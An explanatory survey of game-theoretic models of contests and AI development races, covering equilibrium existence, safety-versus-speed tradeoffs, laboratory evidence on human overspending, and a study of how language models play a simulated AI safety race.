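1. Suppose both invest the same amount. An extra unit adds to a developer's win rate at a rate of τ/4 = 0.25 and costs only 0.2, so each would gain by investing slightly more.
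2. Suppose one is behind. Its payoff curves upwards until it draws level, so no positive amount below its rival's can be best. The trailing developer must therefore invest nothing.
3. Against a rival who invests nothing, the leader does best by investing 0.96 units, where the gain from an extra unit has fallen to 0.2. It wins 72% of comparisons and earns about 0.53 after costs.
4. The trailing developer wins the other 28%, for a payoff of 0.28. By investing 1.92 units, it would move as far ahead as it was behind. It would then win 72% and earn 0.34 after costs, so it prefers to leapfrog the leader.

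Step 4 works for any τ above 4α. The leader earns 0.031 more by investing than the 0.5 it would have earned by investing nothing and tying. Raman and colleagues show that the trailing developer gains twice that surplus by leapfrogging, a gain of 0.062 here.

The argument in this example's appendix rules out only pure equilibria, although the appendix is titled "Situations Where an Equilibrium Doesn't Exist". Nobody would invest more than 1/α = 5 units, and payoffs are continuous, so Glicksberg's theorem guarantees a mixed equilibrium. The game is Hirshleifer's contest in different units, with k = τ and v = 1/α, so the condition τ > 4α is the same as kv > 4. *Equilibrium in the symmetric Hirshleifer contest* (Ewerhart and Sun, 2018) proves that this contest has exactly one equilibrium, in which players choose from a finite set of amounts that includes zero.

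For τ = 1 and α = 0.2, two amounts are enough. Each developer invests nothing about 40% of the time and about 1.78 units the other 60%. Against such a rival, the two choices compare as follows:

| Investment | Wins if the rival invests 0 | Wins if the rival invests 1.78 | Average win rate | Cost | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 14% | 29% | 0 | 0.29 |
| 1.78 | 86% | 50% | 64% | 0.36 | 0.29 |

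Every other amount earns less. If both invested nothing, each would earn 0.5, but either could then gain by investing.

If τ is 0.8 or less, each developer does best by investing nothing, whatever the other does, so a pure equilibrium exists even though returns do not diminish. The theorem's condition also fails in this range, which confirms that the condition is stricter than necessary.

### Searching for the best result

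In these contests, players choose their performance or their odds directly, but often they can only pay to try something and see how good it is. *Search Contests* (Ozdenoren and Erkurt, 2026) studies players who pay a cost c for each random draw, such as a prototype. They can make as many draws as they like and stop at any time, but they cannot see one another's draws. The player who submits the best draw wins a fixed prize v.

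The symmetric equilibrium uses a definite stopping rule. Every player accepts the first draw above a common threshold. A draw exactly at the threshold is certain to lose, because all the rivals submit something better, so it is worth nothing. A player is indifferent between accepting it and continuing, which means that continuing is worth nothing either. The next draw must therefore pay for itself on average. If q is the chance that it passes the threshold, and a draw that does so beats the other n − 1 submissions with probability 1/n, then

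q(1/n)v = c, or q = nc/v.

If the prize is 100 and each draw costs 1, two players will each accept only the best 2% of draws. They make 50 draws each on average, so expected total spending is 100. With five players, each accepts the best 5% and makes 20 draws on average, so the total is again 100. The minimum quality a player accepts depends on the distribution of results, but the chance of accepting a draw and the average spending do not.

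Average total spending equals the value of the prize, as in the first-price all-pay auction with equal bidders. Here, however, the randomness comes from the draws, and no player can buy a result just above a rival's. Total spending still varies widely. In the two-player example, it exceeds 100 about 40% of the time and 200 about 9% of the time, and it has no upper limit.

This is the only equilibrium with two players and the only symmetric one with three or more. Ozdenoren and Erkurt note that asymmetric equilibria also exist in the larger contests. In these, some players set a higher threshold for an acceptable draw than the rest, and those with the lower threshold earn nothing on average.

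If the rules limit the number of draws, players keep some profit on average. If players can also go back to an earlier draw, the contest still has a unique symmetric threshold. Dividing the prize among several players has less effect than in a Tullock contest. As long as the player in last place gets nothing, the threshold depends only on the total prize money.

All of these results assume a fixed prize, so a better draw helps only if it beats the rivals' draws. Ozdenoren and Erkurt mention AI laboratories tuning model architectures as a similar case that doesn't quite fit. A laboratory's earnings depend on how good its result is, and more than one laboratory can profit. A laboratory might then have reason to keep searching for an exceptional result even after overtaking every rival, and the value of a single prize would no longer determine total spending.

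## What bounds the race in models of AI development

Developers in published models of AI races choose whether to race, how to divide a fixed resource, how fast to move or when to stop, but not how much money to spend. Most of these choices have built-in limits, so the main questions are which equilibrium results and how dangerous it is. Most of the models include a disaster that would hurt every developer, whoever caused it. This shared danger gives a developer a reason to hold back only if doing so makes the disaster less likely.

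### Race or hold back

In the simplest models, each developer either races or holds back, so Nash's theorem guarantees an equilibrium. Many people describe this game as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each developer does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither raced. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) sets out this view as a table of payoffs and then disputes it, partly because racing makes the opponent more likely to race.

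Whether the game is a prisoner's dilemma depends on the danger. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), two developers either always take safety precautions or never do. If p is the probability that an unsafe developer loses everything, each developer's expected payoffs are:

| | Rival always safe | Rival always unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Always safe | 59 | 5.4 |
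| Always unsafe | 121.6(1 − p) | 68(1 − p) |

When p is below 0.515, a developer does better by being unsafe whatever its rival does. The game is a prisoner's dilemma only if p is also above 0.13, because below that level both developers prefer both being unsafe to both being safe. Between 0.515 and 0.921, both being safe and both being unsafe are equilibria. At p = 0.7, for example, a developer should be safe if it thinks its rival is more than 40% likely to be safe. Above 0.921, the only equilibrium is for both to be safe.

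In this game, a disaster hurts only the developer that cut corners on safety. If one disaster with the same probability p destroyed both developers' payoffs instead, a safe developer facing an unsafe rival would expect 5.4(1 − p), while an unsafe one would expect 68(1 − p). Being unsafe would be the better reply to an unsafe rival at every p below 1, so mutual racing would remain an equilibrium however likely the disaster.

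Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, finds the same effect in a race where each side chooses when to act and wants to act first. Each side compares the value of leading with the value of following. Ruin would be equally bad for a leader and a follower, so it cancels out of the comparison.

A penalty that falls only on the unsafe developer doesn't cancel out. In *To regulate or not* (2019), teams share a market in proportion to their speed, but an unsafe team may be found out and lose its share for that round. Suppose two teams compete for 100 per round, safety costs 10, and an unsafe team moves twice as fast as a safe one. If only that round's returns count, both teams are unsafe when the chance of being found out is below about 23%, and both are safe when it is above 40%. Between those values, the game has equilibria in which one team is safe and the other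 is not.

Longer rivalries can be modelled as a sequence of such games. Root (2026) models the rivalry between the United States and China this way in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*.

### Dividing a fixed resource

In an early formal model of an AI race, by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2016), teams can trade safety for speed. As *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) describes it, each team has a capability between 0 and a fixed maximum, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. More safety makes a team slower. The fastest team builds the AI, and that team's safety level is the probability of avoiding disaster. If there is no disaster, the winner gets 1 and the others get 1 − e, where e measures the teams' enmity, so at e = 1 losing is as bad as a disaster.

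The model has three versions, in which teams know nobody's capability, only their own, or everyone's. When teams know everyone's capability, suppose the leader is ahead by Δ and chooses safety s. The second team would have to reduce its own safety to just below s − Δ to overtake the leader. Its payoff would then be about s − Δ, compared with (1 − e)s for losing, where e is the enmity between teams. It therefore stays behind as long as s is no more than Δ/e. With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, the leader can choose safety as high as 0.4 without being overtaken, which leaves a 60% chance of disaster. If enmity rises to 1, that chance rises to 80%.

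*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) limits the race with a scarce resource that each firm divides between speed and safety. Putting more into speed improves a firm's chance of reaching AGI first but leaves less for safety. When a fixed pool of resources is spread over more firms, a larger share goes to speed, and AGI is more likely to end in catastrophe when it arrives.

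The model also has a critical market size, below which reaching AGI has a positive expected value for a firm. Above it, the value is negative, but firms still race. To see why, suppose that winning is worth 100, a catastrophe means a loss of 300 for everyone, and the chance of catastrophe is 30%. Reaching AGI is then worth 70 − 90 = −20 to the winner. But if two rivals are already racing, a third firm expects −90 if it stays out. If it joins and the danger stays the same, it has a one-in-three chance of winning and expects about −67.

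Limiting firms' resources does not always make the race safer. Extra resources bring AGI sooner in any market, but whether they raise or lower the risk of catastrophe depends on whether the market is above or below the critical size. The Harris School of Public Policy (2026), where two of the paper's authors work, explains that with few competitors, better-resourced firms may put more into safety as well as speed.

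### Choosing a share of compute

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three labs whose computing power doubles every six months whatever they do. Each lab chooses a constant share of its computing power for research into more capable AI. Another 5% goes to safety research and the rest serves customers, so the share for capability research cannot exceed 95%. The race covers a takeoff period, which starts with AI that can automate machine-learning engineering and ends with AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. A catastrophe at any lab destroys every lab's stake.

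Labs also compete for a commercial prize. Their odds of winning it depend on their arrival dates, through the same logistic formula as in the leaderboard model. A one-year head start multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by about 2.5.

Slowing down gives safety research more time. Gan measures the benefit by how much another month of delay reduces the cumulative hazard, which is the sum of the monthly disaster rates over the takeoff period. A common rule for all labs would accept another month if it reduced that sum by 0.0025. A racing lab requires a reduction of about 0.083, because its own delay removes only a third of the danger and costs it ground in the contest. The results are:

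| | Research share | Takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three racing labs | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Three labs, no prize for speed | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Two racing labs | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| Four or five racing labs | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |

The first row consists of assumptions. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and set the strength of the contest so that labs would choose a 50% research share. The model then produced the 69 months under a common rule. With four or five labs, only the 95% limit keeps research from going higher.

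No contest strength makes the assumed 50% an equilibrium if the takeoff period is shorter than about 13 months or the assumed chance of catastrophe is below about 11.8%. In a shorter takeoff, each month is more dangerous, so speeding up avoids more exposure and delay is worth less. With a nine-month takeoff, a lab whose rivals choose 50% does better by cutting its research almost to zero or raising it to 95%. When the assumed chance of catastrophe is below the 11.8% threshold, labs want to exceed 50% even with no prize for speed.

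The race can still have an equilibrium despite these failures. If the contest keeps its original strength, labs with a nine-month or 12-month takeoff race at the 95% limit. In one case, with safety research half as productive as assumed, Gan's numerical search found no equilibrium in which all labs choose the same share. Even there, payoffs are continuous and shares are bounded, so Glicksberg's theorem guarantees an equilibrium once a share of zero is allowed, although labs may have to randomise.

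Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues expect rivals to slow down if one firm can credibly commit to doing so. In Gan's model, if one lab adopts the 0.06% share by itself, the others cut theirs only from 50% to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe falls to 57%. If every lab published its findings at once, no lab could get ahead, and together they would choose the same pace as under a common rule.

### Races that could go on for ever

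In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) set no limit on how long a race can last. Two firms advance their technology at a fixed speed, and each chooses when, if ever, to stop for good. A firm's profits rise with its own technology and fall with its rival's. While either firm is still advancing, a disaster that ends both firms' profits may occur, at a rate that depends on the more advanced technology. Once both stop, a disaster can no longer occur, and they continue to earn from what they have built.

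Because profits can keep growing, a late stopping date isn't necessarily worse than stopping at once, so the simple truncation argument does not apply. Fudenberg and Koh instead assume that payoffs are finite even in the best case, where the rival never develops anything. This requires profits, weighted by the chance of surviving to earn them, to grow more slowly than they are discounted. For example, if profits grow by 50% a year and the disaster rate is 10% a year, the weighted profits grow by 40% a year. The payoff from never stopping is then infinite at a discount rate of 30% but finite at 45%.

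They also treat "never" as a possible stopping date and define distance so that very late dates are close to it. This makes the set of dates compact. The payoff from stopping very late approaches the payoff from never stopping, so probability that shifts to later and later dates converges to an allowed choice. The larger-number game has no such choice at the limit.

When both firms have reached the same technology level, a small advance by one raises all its future profits by some percentage if its rival stands still, but it also puts all those profits at risk. The firms' stopping threshold is the first level at which the disaster rate is at least as high as this proportional growth in profits.

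Suppose a firm's own progress raises its profits by 50% a year and its rival's progress lowers them by 25%. The disaster rate starts at 10% a year and grows by 40% a year. If the firms can observe each other perfectly, both stop in every equilibrium when the disaster rate reaches 50%, which takes ln(5)/0.4, or about four years. By then, there is a 63% chance that a disaster has happened. If they could agree on a common stopping date, they would take account of the harm they do to each other and stop when the disaster rate reached 25%, after 2.3 years and with a 31% chance of disaster.

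The proof that no equilibrium goes beyond the threshold works backwards:

1. If one firm has already stopped, the other stops at the threshold, because further progress is no longer worth the risk.
2. If both are still active there, either can stop, knowing that the other will see this and stop too.
3. Continuing earns a firm at most what it would earn if its rival stood still, which is less than it gets when both stop. So neither continues.

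The rising danger gives the race an end point, which an unlimited dollar auction lacks. In some versions one firm stops earlier, but at least one always gets as far as a monopolist would.

Fudenberg and Koh prove that this game has a subgame perfect equilibrium in pure strategies. They pick one firm to stop first and let it choose its best date, given how the other will respond. But an equilibrium does not have to end the race. If the disaster rate in the example levelled off at 20%, profit growth would always exceed it, and both firms would race until disaster struck, provided discounting kept payoffs finite.

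If the danger remained after both firms stopped, it would restrain them only while it was growing, because stopping would not reduce a constant danger, however severe. A higher constant level could even prolong the race, since the firms would have less future profit to protect.

### Slow detection and low trust

Stopping is attractive in this model because the rival responds by stopping too. Fudenberg and Koh therefore consider what happens if the rival learns about it only after a random delay. In one of their examples, profits respond to progress at the same rates as above, the discount rate is 10% a year, and disaster strikes after one year on average. If both firms stop now, each gets 10 times its current annual profit, while racing for ever is worth only 1.18 times. The value of stopping first depends on the delay:

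| Average delay before the rival finds out | Value of stopping first |
|---|---|
| None | 10 |
| 1 year | 4.7 |
| 5 years | 1.9 |
| 15 years | 1.18 |
| 20 years | 1.07 |

If the detection delay averages more than 15 years, neither firm gains by stopping alone, so racing forever is an equilibrium. Stopping in finite time is also an equilibrium.

Fifteen years is a very long delay when a disaster is likely within a year, but the limit depends on the other parameters. With a disaster rate of 60% a year and a discount rate of 30%, the limit is only about 2.3 years.

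With faster detection, the race in the example ends in finite time in every equilibrium. Each firm would still rather stop second, because the firm that stops second gains ground until it learns that its rival has stopped, so the result resembles a war of attrition. As detection improves, the average overshoot beyond the threshold shrinks towards zero.

Firms may also doubt that their rival would ever stop. Fudenberg and Koh assume that each firm has some chance of being a type that always races. In the same example, with an average detection delay of two years, the outcome depends on the chance that the rival is rational:

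- Below about 9%, firms race for ever in every equilibrium.
- Between 9% and 17%, immediate stopping by rational firms and endless racing are both equilibria.
- Above 17%, stopping first is worthwhile unless a rational rival is also unlikely to stop. At 50%, the probability that two rational firms race for ever is at most 4.4%.

So little trust is enough here because racing is worth so little compared with stopping together.

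Detecting sooner that a rival has stopped can at first make the race harder to end. Suppose each firm thinks there is about an 8% chance that the other is rational. If detection takes more than about 2.3 years on average, rational firms can stop together in equilibrium. If it takes between about seven months and 2.3 years, every equilibrium is an endless race, because each firm prefers to keep going until it has confirmed that the other has stopped. Stopping first becomes worthwhile only when the delay is less than about seven months, because the rival then responds quickly enough.

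### Slowing down and starting again

Real developers can pause and resume, as can the two firms in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), which choose any speed from 0 to 1 at every moment. Safety research advances at a fixed speed between 0 and 1, and a disaster can occur only while the leading firm's technology is ahead of safety research. Developing faster has no direct cost, but the maximum speed limits how fast profits can grow, and the discount rate is high enough to keep payoffs finite when the firms' technologies are equally advanced.

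Suppose safety research advances at half the maximum speed. At full speed, a firm's own progress raises its profits by 20% a year and its rival's progress lowers them by 10%. The discount rate is 30%, and the disaster rate is constant whenever the leader is ahead of safety. Fudenberg and Koh's formulas give three ranges:

| Disaster rate per year | Always racing | Keeping pace with safety |
|---|---|---|
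| Below 5% | Equilibrium | Not sustainable |
| 5% to 10% | Equilibrium | Equilibrium |
| Above 10% | Not an equilibrium | Equilibrium |

Profits grow 5 percentage points faster when both firms race than when both keep pace with safety. If the disaster rate is below 5%, keeping pace can't last, because either firm could race ahead and do at least as well as in a joint race. If the disaster rate is above 10%, a leader gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival always races. The leader's speed determines the danger, so a firm that is behind cannot reduce it by slowing down.

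At a disaster rate of 9%, pacing is worth 4.0 times current annual profit to each firm, and racing is worth 3.4 times. Both firms prefer pacing, but racing is also an equilibrium, so they may fail to coordinate on pacing.

Hidden progress makes pacing harder to sustain. In another version, a firm deploys a model after a lag following its internal development, and the model becomes visible, profitable and dangerous only at deployment. A firm that secretly speeds up can therefore build a lead before its rival responds by racing. At a disaster rate of 9%, pacing can be an equilibrium with a lag of up to about six years, but at 6% the limit is about 10 months. Above 10%, pacing can be an equilibrium whatever the lag.

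### An unknown danger threshold

Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, models a race in which each player chooses how powerful to make its technology, from 0 to a fixed maximum. A catastrophe occurs if the highest choice exceeds a critical level that no player knows in advance. Otherwise, the players compete for a prize in a Tullock contest, with their technological power in place of spending.

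It is always an equilibrium for every player to choose the maximum. A player who chose less would be less likely to win and would not make anyone safer, because the danger depends only on the highest choice. Other equilibria may exist, but in every pure equilibrium all players choose the same level, even if they value winning differently. The player who values winning most determines which levels can be equilibria.

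With two players, a Tullock exponent of 3 and danger that rises in proportion to power, the safest equilibrium has a 6.7% chance of catastrophe if each player values the prize at a tenth of the harm from a catastrophe. Any higher level of power, up to the maximum, is also an equilibrium if both players choose it. A single developer would choose a completely safe level, since it would win the prize anyway.

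In this example, the safest equilibrium becomes less dangerous as the number of competitors grows. The chance of catastrophe is 6.1% with three players, 4.7% with five and 3.4% with ten. Polborn's formula gives lower chances of 4.5% for five players and 2.6% for ten, but it accounts only for small changes, and at those levels a player would gain from a larger jump. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model has the opposite trend. In Polborn's model, adding players doesn't take resources away from safety, and a small increase in power is less likely to win the prize against many rivals.

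Without the fixed maximum, the game may have no equilibrium in pure strategies. This happens with two players and the same prize and exponent if each doubling of power reduces the chance of survival by less than about 5%. At any common level of power, each player then gains by going slightly further. When there is a maximum, both players choose it.

### Where existence is assumed and where it is proved

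These models differ in how much work it takes to establish that an equilibrium exists:

| Model | Choice | Limit | Why an equilibrium exists |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* | Safe or unsafe | Two options | Nash's theorem |
| Gan | Share of compute | 95% | Numerical checks of each reported case |
| Polborn | Power of the technology | Fixed maximum | Everyone at the maximum is an equilibrium |
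| Fudenberg and Koh, permanent stopping | Stopping date | None, but payoffs are finite | Proof |
| Fudenberg and Koh, variable speed | Speed at each moment | Maximum speed | Explicit strategies for every level of danger |

In the first three models, an equilibrium exists mainly because choices are limited. Existence is most clearly a proven result in the model with permanent stopping, because firms there may race for as long as they like. Fudenberg and Koh also prove that an equilibrium exists when detection is slow, provided the stopping threshold is finite.

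Fudenberg and Koh's variable-speed model needs an extra convention because, when firms can change speed at any instant, the same pair of strategies may be consistent with several paths of events. Each firm values a pair of strategies by the path that is best for itself, and in equilibrium the same path must be best for both firms.

None of these models lets developers choose how much to spend on computing power. Gan's labs divide a supply that grows at a fixed rate, and Fudenberg and Koh's firms pay nothing to go faster. Polborn discusses costly investment only as an extension, in which a high enough cost could keep players from always choosing the maximum. The models show how danger affects the pace of a race, but not whether a contest in compute spending would have an equilibrium if developers could raise unlimited funds.

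## How people and language models play these games

In laboratory versions of these contests, people usually spend more than equilibrium predicts. Practice reduces the excess but doesn't always remove it. Dechenaux, Kovenock and Sheremeta (2015) review the experiments in *A survey of experimental research on contests, all-pay auctions and tournaments*. Overspending is common in Tullock lottery contests and in all-pay auctions with more than two bidders. It is generally smaller in tournaments that reward the best performers, and some experiments with two-bidder all-pay auctions found none.

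### Sealed bids in the laboratory

In *An Experimental Investigation of Overdissipation in the All Pay Auction*, Lugovskyy, Puzzello and Tucker (2008) ran first-price all-pay auctions with 144 students in New Zealand. Students bid in groups of four for a prize of 1,000 francs, an experimental currency that they later exchanged for dollars. They played 60 rounds, and bids had no upper limit. In equilibrium, nobody bids more than 1,000, and the four bids add up to 1,000 on average.

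The students' bids added up to more than that. The excess shrank over the rounds but did not disappear, whether the same four students stayed together or the groups changed every round. Students also often bid more than 1,000, which loses money even if the bid wins.

Lugovskyy and colleagues suspected that people who come to take part in an auction dislike bidding zero, so they let bids start at −1,000. A student who made that bid received 1,000 francs. This change lowers every equilibrium bid by 1,000 but leaves the strategic problem the same. With it, the overspending vanished and bids came into line with equilibrium when the same four students stayed together. However, a student who did not compete now earned 1,000 francs a round instead of nothing, which may have made staying out more attractive for reasons other than a dislike of bidding zero.

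An earlier experiment by Potters, de Vries and van Winden found no general overspending. Lugovskyy and colleagues point out that it used pairs of bidders, for whom the equilibrium is unique. It also lasted 30 rounds, at least twice as long as other early experiments, and gave bidders only slightly more money per round than the prize was worth. Any of these differences could explain the result.

### Dollar auctions in the laboratory

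Hafenbrädl and Woike, in *Competitive Escalation and Interventions*, auctioned 10 Swiss francs to groups of four under the dollar auction's rules, with no cap on bids. The bidders were students or executives with at least seven years' experience, and all had to pass a test on the rules first. Some groups also had some form of preparation:

| Bidders and preparation | Groups in which a bid passed 10 francs |
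|---|---|
| Students, none | 6 of 7 |
| Students, after one dollar auction | 1 of 7 |
| Students, after an ordinary auction | 5 of 7 |
| Students, after setting themselves a limit | 5 of 7 |
| Students, after seeing earlier groups' results | 1 of 7 |
| Executives, none | 4 of 7 |
| Executives, after one dollar auction | 3 of 7 |

In the first row, even the winners lost 4.64 francs on average. The executives lost an average of 5.07 francs each in their first auction, so a typical group paid about 30 francs for a prize of 10. Players who care only about money would not lose on average in any equilibrium, because each could stay out at no cost.

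Seven groups per row is a small sample, but a later online experiment with about 1,000 people supported the main pattern. Experience and information about other people's losses reduced escalation, while setting a limit did not.

With only two bidders, spending was closer to the value of the prize. In *The Dollar Auction Game*, Morone, Nuzzo and Caferra (2016) had 16 individuals bid one against one and 32 others bid in two-person teams. Each side faced the same opponent ten times for a prize of 10 units, worth one euro. One auction chosen at random counted for payment.

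The listed bids total an average of about 17 units per auction for individuals and 12 for teams. Among individuals, the average fell from about 20 in the first five rounds to 14 in the last five. One pair accounts for some of the excess, with bids of 60 and 59 in one round and 45 and 44 in the next. Without those two auctions, the individuals' average is still about 15.

Morone and colleagues compare these bids with an equilibrium in which one side bids the minimum and the other stays out. Rejecting that prediction does not rule out the auction's other equilibria, some of which involve long bidding wars. But even in those, total payments average no more than 10. The winning bid passed 10 in 26 of the 80 auctions between individuals (32.5%), compared with about 13% in the most expensive two-bidder equilibrium described earlier.

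### Why people overspend

One explanation is that people enjoy winning, which in theory works like a larger prize. If winning felt as good as an extra 5 francs, people would bid up to 15 francs for a 10-franc prize in an ordinary auction too. When Hafenbrädl and Woike ran ordinary auctions, only two students bid more than 10 francs, and neither went over by more than half a franc.

The urge to win may still grow during the auction. Hafenbrädl and Woike argue that time pressure and rivalry put bidders in an excited state that they don't foresee when calm. This would explain why setting limits did not help. Of 28 students who set one, 24 chose 10 francs or less, but 11 went over their own limit. One auction in this condition reached 111 francs. The students had less than that at stake, because they could lose only what they had earned during the session and always kept at least 3 francs.

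But people overbid even without a human rival. In an online version, people who knew they were bidding against a computer program competed for 50 cents, and their highest bids averaged about 65 cents. Why seeing other groups' losses helps bidders also has a simpler explanation than excitement. Someone who learns that bids pass 10 francs in most auctions has reason to expect that her rivals won't quit, and therefore to stop early.

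Mistakes may also explain the overspending, which would fit with bidders improving with practice. Anderson, Goeree and Holt modelled bidders who usually, but not always, choose the better bid. Their model predicts that overspending grows with the number of bidders. According to Lugovskyy and colleagues, Gneezy and Smorodinsky tested this with groups of four to twelve and found that group size made no difference in later rounds.

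One bidder in the experiment by Morone and colleagues made a more specific mistake, reasoning that when a rival bids 10, raising from 9 to 11 cuts the loss from 9 to 1. This is true only if the rival then stops bidding. Before their online auction for a 50-cent prize began, Hafenbrädl and Woike asked some bidders to imagine this situation, with bids at 48 and 50 cents. Those bidders escalated about as much as bidders who had not been asked, so failing to foresee the situation is not enough to explain escalation.

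People may also keep spending because they are reluctant to write off what they have already spent (the sunk-cost fallacy). This cannot explain overspending within a sealed-bid auction, where a player has spent nothing when she chooses her bid. It could matter in a dollar auction, but its effect is hard to isolate there because each raise also buys a new chance to win the prize.

*The Sunk-Cost Fallacy in Penny Auctions* (2015) examines online auctions in which bidders can't recover what they spend, and a bidder wins only when everyone else stops. In any equilibrium that does not end immediately, each bid has an expected profit of zero. Across 166,000 auctions, however, the sellers' average profit margin was above 50%. Cash prizes brought in 204% of their face value on average, so bidders were not simply misjudging what an object was worth. The sunk-cost fallacy could explain the high revenue,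 but so could enjoyment of winning or overconfidence that rivals would quit.

### People in an AI race

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* tested the safe-or-unsafe game from the previous section on people recruited online. The main analysis covers 338 of them. They played in pairs under these rules:

- In each round, both players choose at the same time. A safe choice moves a player forward 1 step and an unsafe one 1.5 steps.
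- Each round also pays a small amount, from 0.6 to 2.4 units, and an unsafe choice always pays more than a safe one.
- After the fifth round and every later one, the race has a 20% chance of ending.
- The player who is further ahead at the end gets a prize of 100 units, worth £2. Players who are level split it.
- A winner may then lose everything. The probability is the share of her choices that were unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%.

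A player who finishes behind faces no risk at all, and there is no shared disaster.

The game has an equilibrium because each round offers only two choices, the prize is fixed, and very long races are too unlikely to affect expected payoffs much. The experiment can test how people behave when an equilibrium exists, but not whether a race with unlimited spending has one.

If players can only be always safe or always unsafe, it is an equilibrium for both to be safe and also for both to be unsafe in the treatments with maximum risks of 60% and 90%, because those risks lie between the thresholds of about 51.5% and 92.1%. If players can also copy their rival's last move, always being safe is not an equilibrium in any of the three treatments, because a rival can make one unsafe choice at the start, stay half a step ahead and win. One unsafe choice in five rounds carries only an 18% risk, even when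 the maximum risk is 90%.

The third column of the table adds two strategies that copy the rival after the first round, one starting safe and the other unsafe. The last column gives people's choices from the second round onwards.

| Maximum risk | Equilibrium play without copying | Equilibrium play with copying | People's unsafe choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Both unsafe | Both unsafe | 64.0% |
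| 60% | Both safe or both unsafe | Both unsafe | 55.8% |
| 90% | Both safe or both unsafe | Both safe | 56.4% |

With copying, the equilibrium is unsafe play when the maximum risk is 60% and safe play when it is 90%, but people behaved almost identically in those two treatments. They were somewhat less cautious when the maximum risk was 10%. A separate test of their willingness to gamble did not predict how often they chose the unsafe option.

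The rival's last move was a better predictor. In a simple statistical model, the odds of an unsafe choice were about 2.4 times as high after the rival had made one. This may reflect imitation, retaliation or an attempt to keep up.

The evidence that falling behind leads players to take risks is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just chosen safely, the odds of an unsafe choice were about a third higher for a player one step behind than for a player who was level. That estimate is statistically significant only in a model that also controls for each player's first choice. The pattern does not hold for players who had just chosen unsafely. The researchers had not planned these analyses in advance, and a player's position partly reflects her own earlier choices, so the results do not show that falling behind causes risk-taking.

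### Language models in the same race

In *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues had seven language models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic play the same race, each against itself. Over the first five rounds, the share of unsafe choices ranged from 17% for GPT-5-nano to 83% for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, compared with 56% for people. The share was 22% for Claude Sonnet 5 and 33% for Claude Opus 5.

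The models also responded differently to the maximum risk. These are the rounded shares of unsafe choices for the five models with detailed figures, starting with the model that responded most to the risk:

| Model | 10% risk | 60% risk | 90% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 72% | 54% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 100% | 80% | 70% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 84% | 71% | 63% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 58% | 50% | 57% |
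| GPT-5-nano | 12% | 15% | 15% |

Claude Opus 5 chose the unsafe move almost every time when the risk was low and almost never when it was high. This fits an equilibrium of the simple game without copying. But the model was playing against itself, so it never met a rival that opens with one unsafe move and then stays ahead. This agreement with the equilibrium therefore does not show that its strategy would work against other players.

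GPT-5.4-nano averaged 54%, close to the human average, but players with similar averages can behave differently. Pham and colleagues sorted the first five rounds of play into eleven common patterns. People used all eleven, while nearly all of GPT-5-nano's play fitted three mostly safe patterns and all of Claude Opus 5's fitted two. More than half of GPT-5.4-nano's play fitted none of the eleven.

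The rival's previous move best predicted the choices of both people and Claude Sonnet 5. For GPT-5-nano, the gap between the players mattered more. In races with three to five players, GPT-5-nano made unsafe choices 33% of the time when it was last and 20% when it was leading or tied for the lead. GPT-5.4-nano chose the unsafe option about 85% of the time in every position.

Instructions had a much larger effect. Describing a company's executive as highly willing to take risks rather than highly cautious raised the share of unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model.

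Several of the seven models are small, cheap versions, so the results are a poor guide to how the strongest systems would play. A model can also choose a valid move without understanding the game. Pham and colleagues checked this in detail only for Qwen2.5-7B, a small model outside the group of seven. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time, but correctly worked out how a move changed the state of the race only 22% of the time and expected payoffs only 17%. When the prompt included the immediate consequences of each choice, the model's share of unsafe choices rose from 52% to 61%, although the uncertainty ranges overlap.

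## What limits AI compute spending in practice

A company's spending on computing power for AI depends on the cash it earns, the money that lenders and shareholders will put up, and the chips and electricity it can get. No general rule caps that spending. These resources are finite, so companies don't have the unlimited choices that leave the larger-number game without an equilibrium. But a company can loosen most of these limits by paying more, so they are a poor guide to how high spending will go.

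### How well the comparison fits

In an all-pay contest, losers get nothing back, but a company that falls behind in AI still owns chips and data centres, which it can use for other work or rent out. Amazon, Alphabet and Microsoft have large businesses renting out computing power. Meta had no such business in April 2026, when Business Standard's *Alphabet, Amazon outpace Meta in AI race during earnings bonanza* compared the four companies, so it would have found its spending harder to recover.

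Recovering some of the money does not make the contest cheaper. Suppose two companies compete for a prize of 100 in a first-price all-pay auction, and the loser forfeits only a share α of its spending. In equilibrium, every amount they use must still earn zero on average. If F is the chance that the rival spends x or less, then

100F − x[F + α(1 − F)] = 0, or F(x) = αx/[100 − (1 − α)x].

| Share the loser forfeits | Average spending per company | Average total | Average total after resale |
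|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 50 | 100 | 100 |
| 50% | 61 | 123 | 100 |
| 10% | 83 | 165 | 100 |

The prospect of getting money back makes high spending less risky, so both companies spend more. The amount they never recover still averages 100.

A company may also struggle to resell its assets just when it needs to. The Bank for International Settlements (BIS) working paper *The AI investment race* cites a 1992 article by Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny on why specialised assets sell cheaply when a whole industry is in trouble. The buyers who could make the best use of them are short of money too. A company could probably find a tenant for its data centres today, but it might not if five companies were pulling back at the same time.

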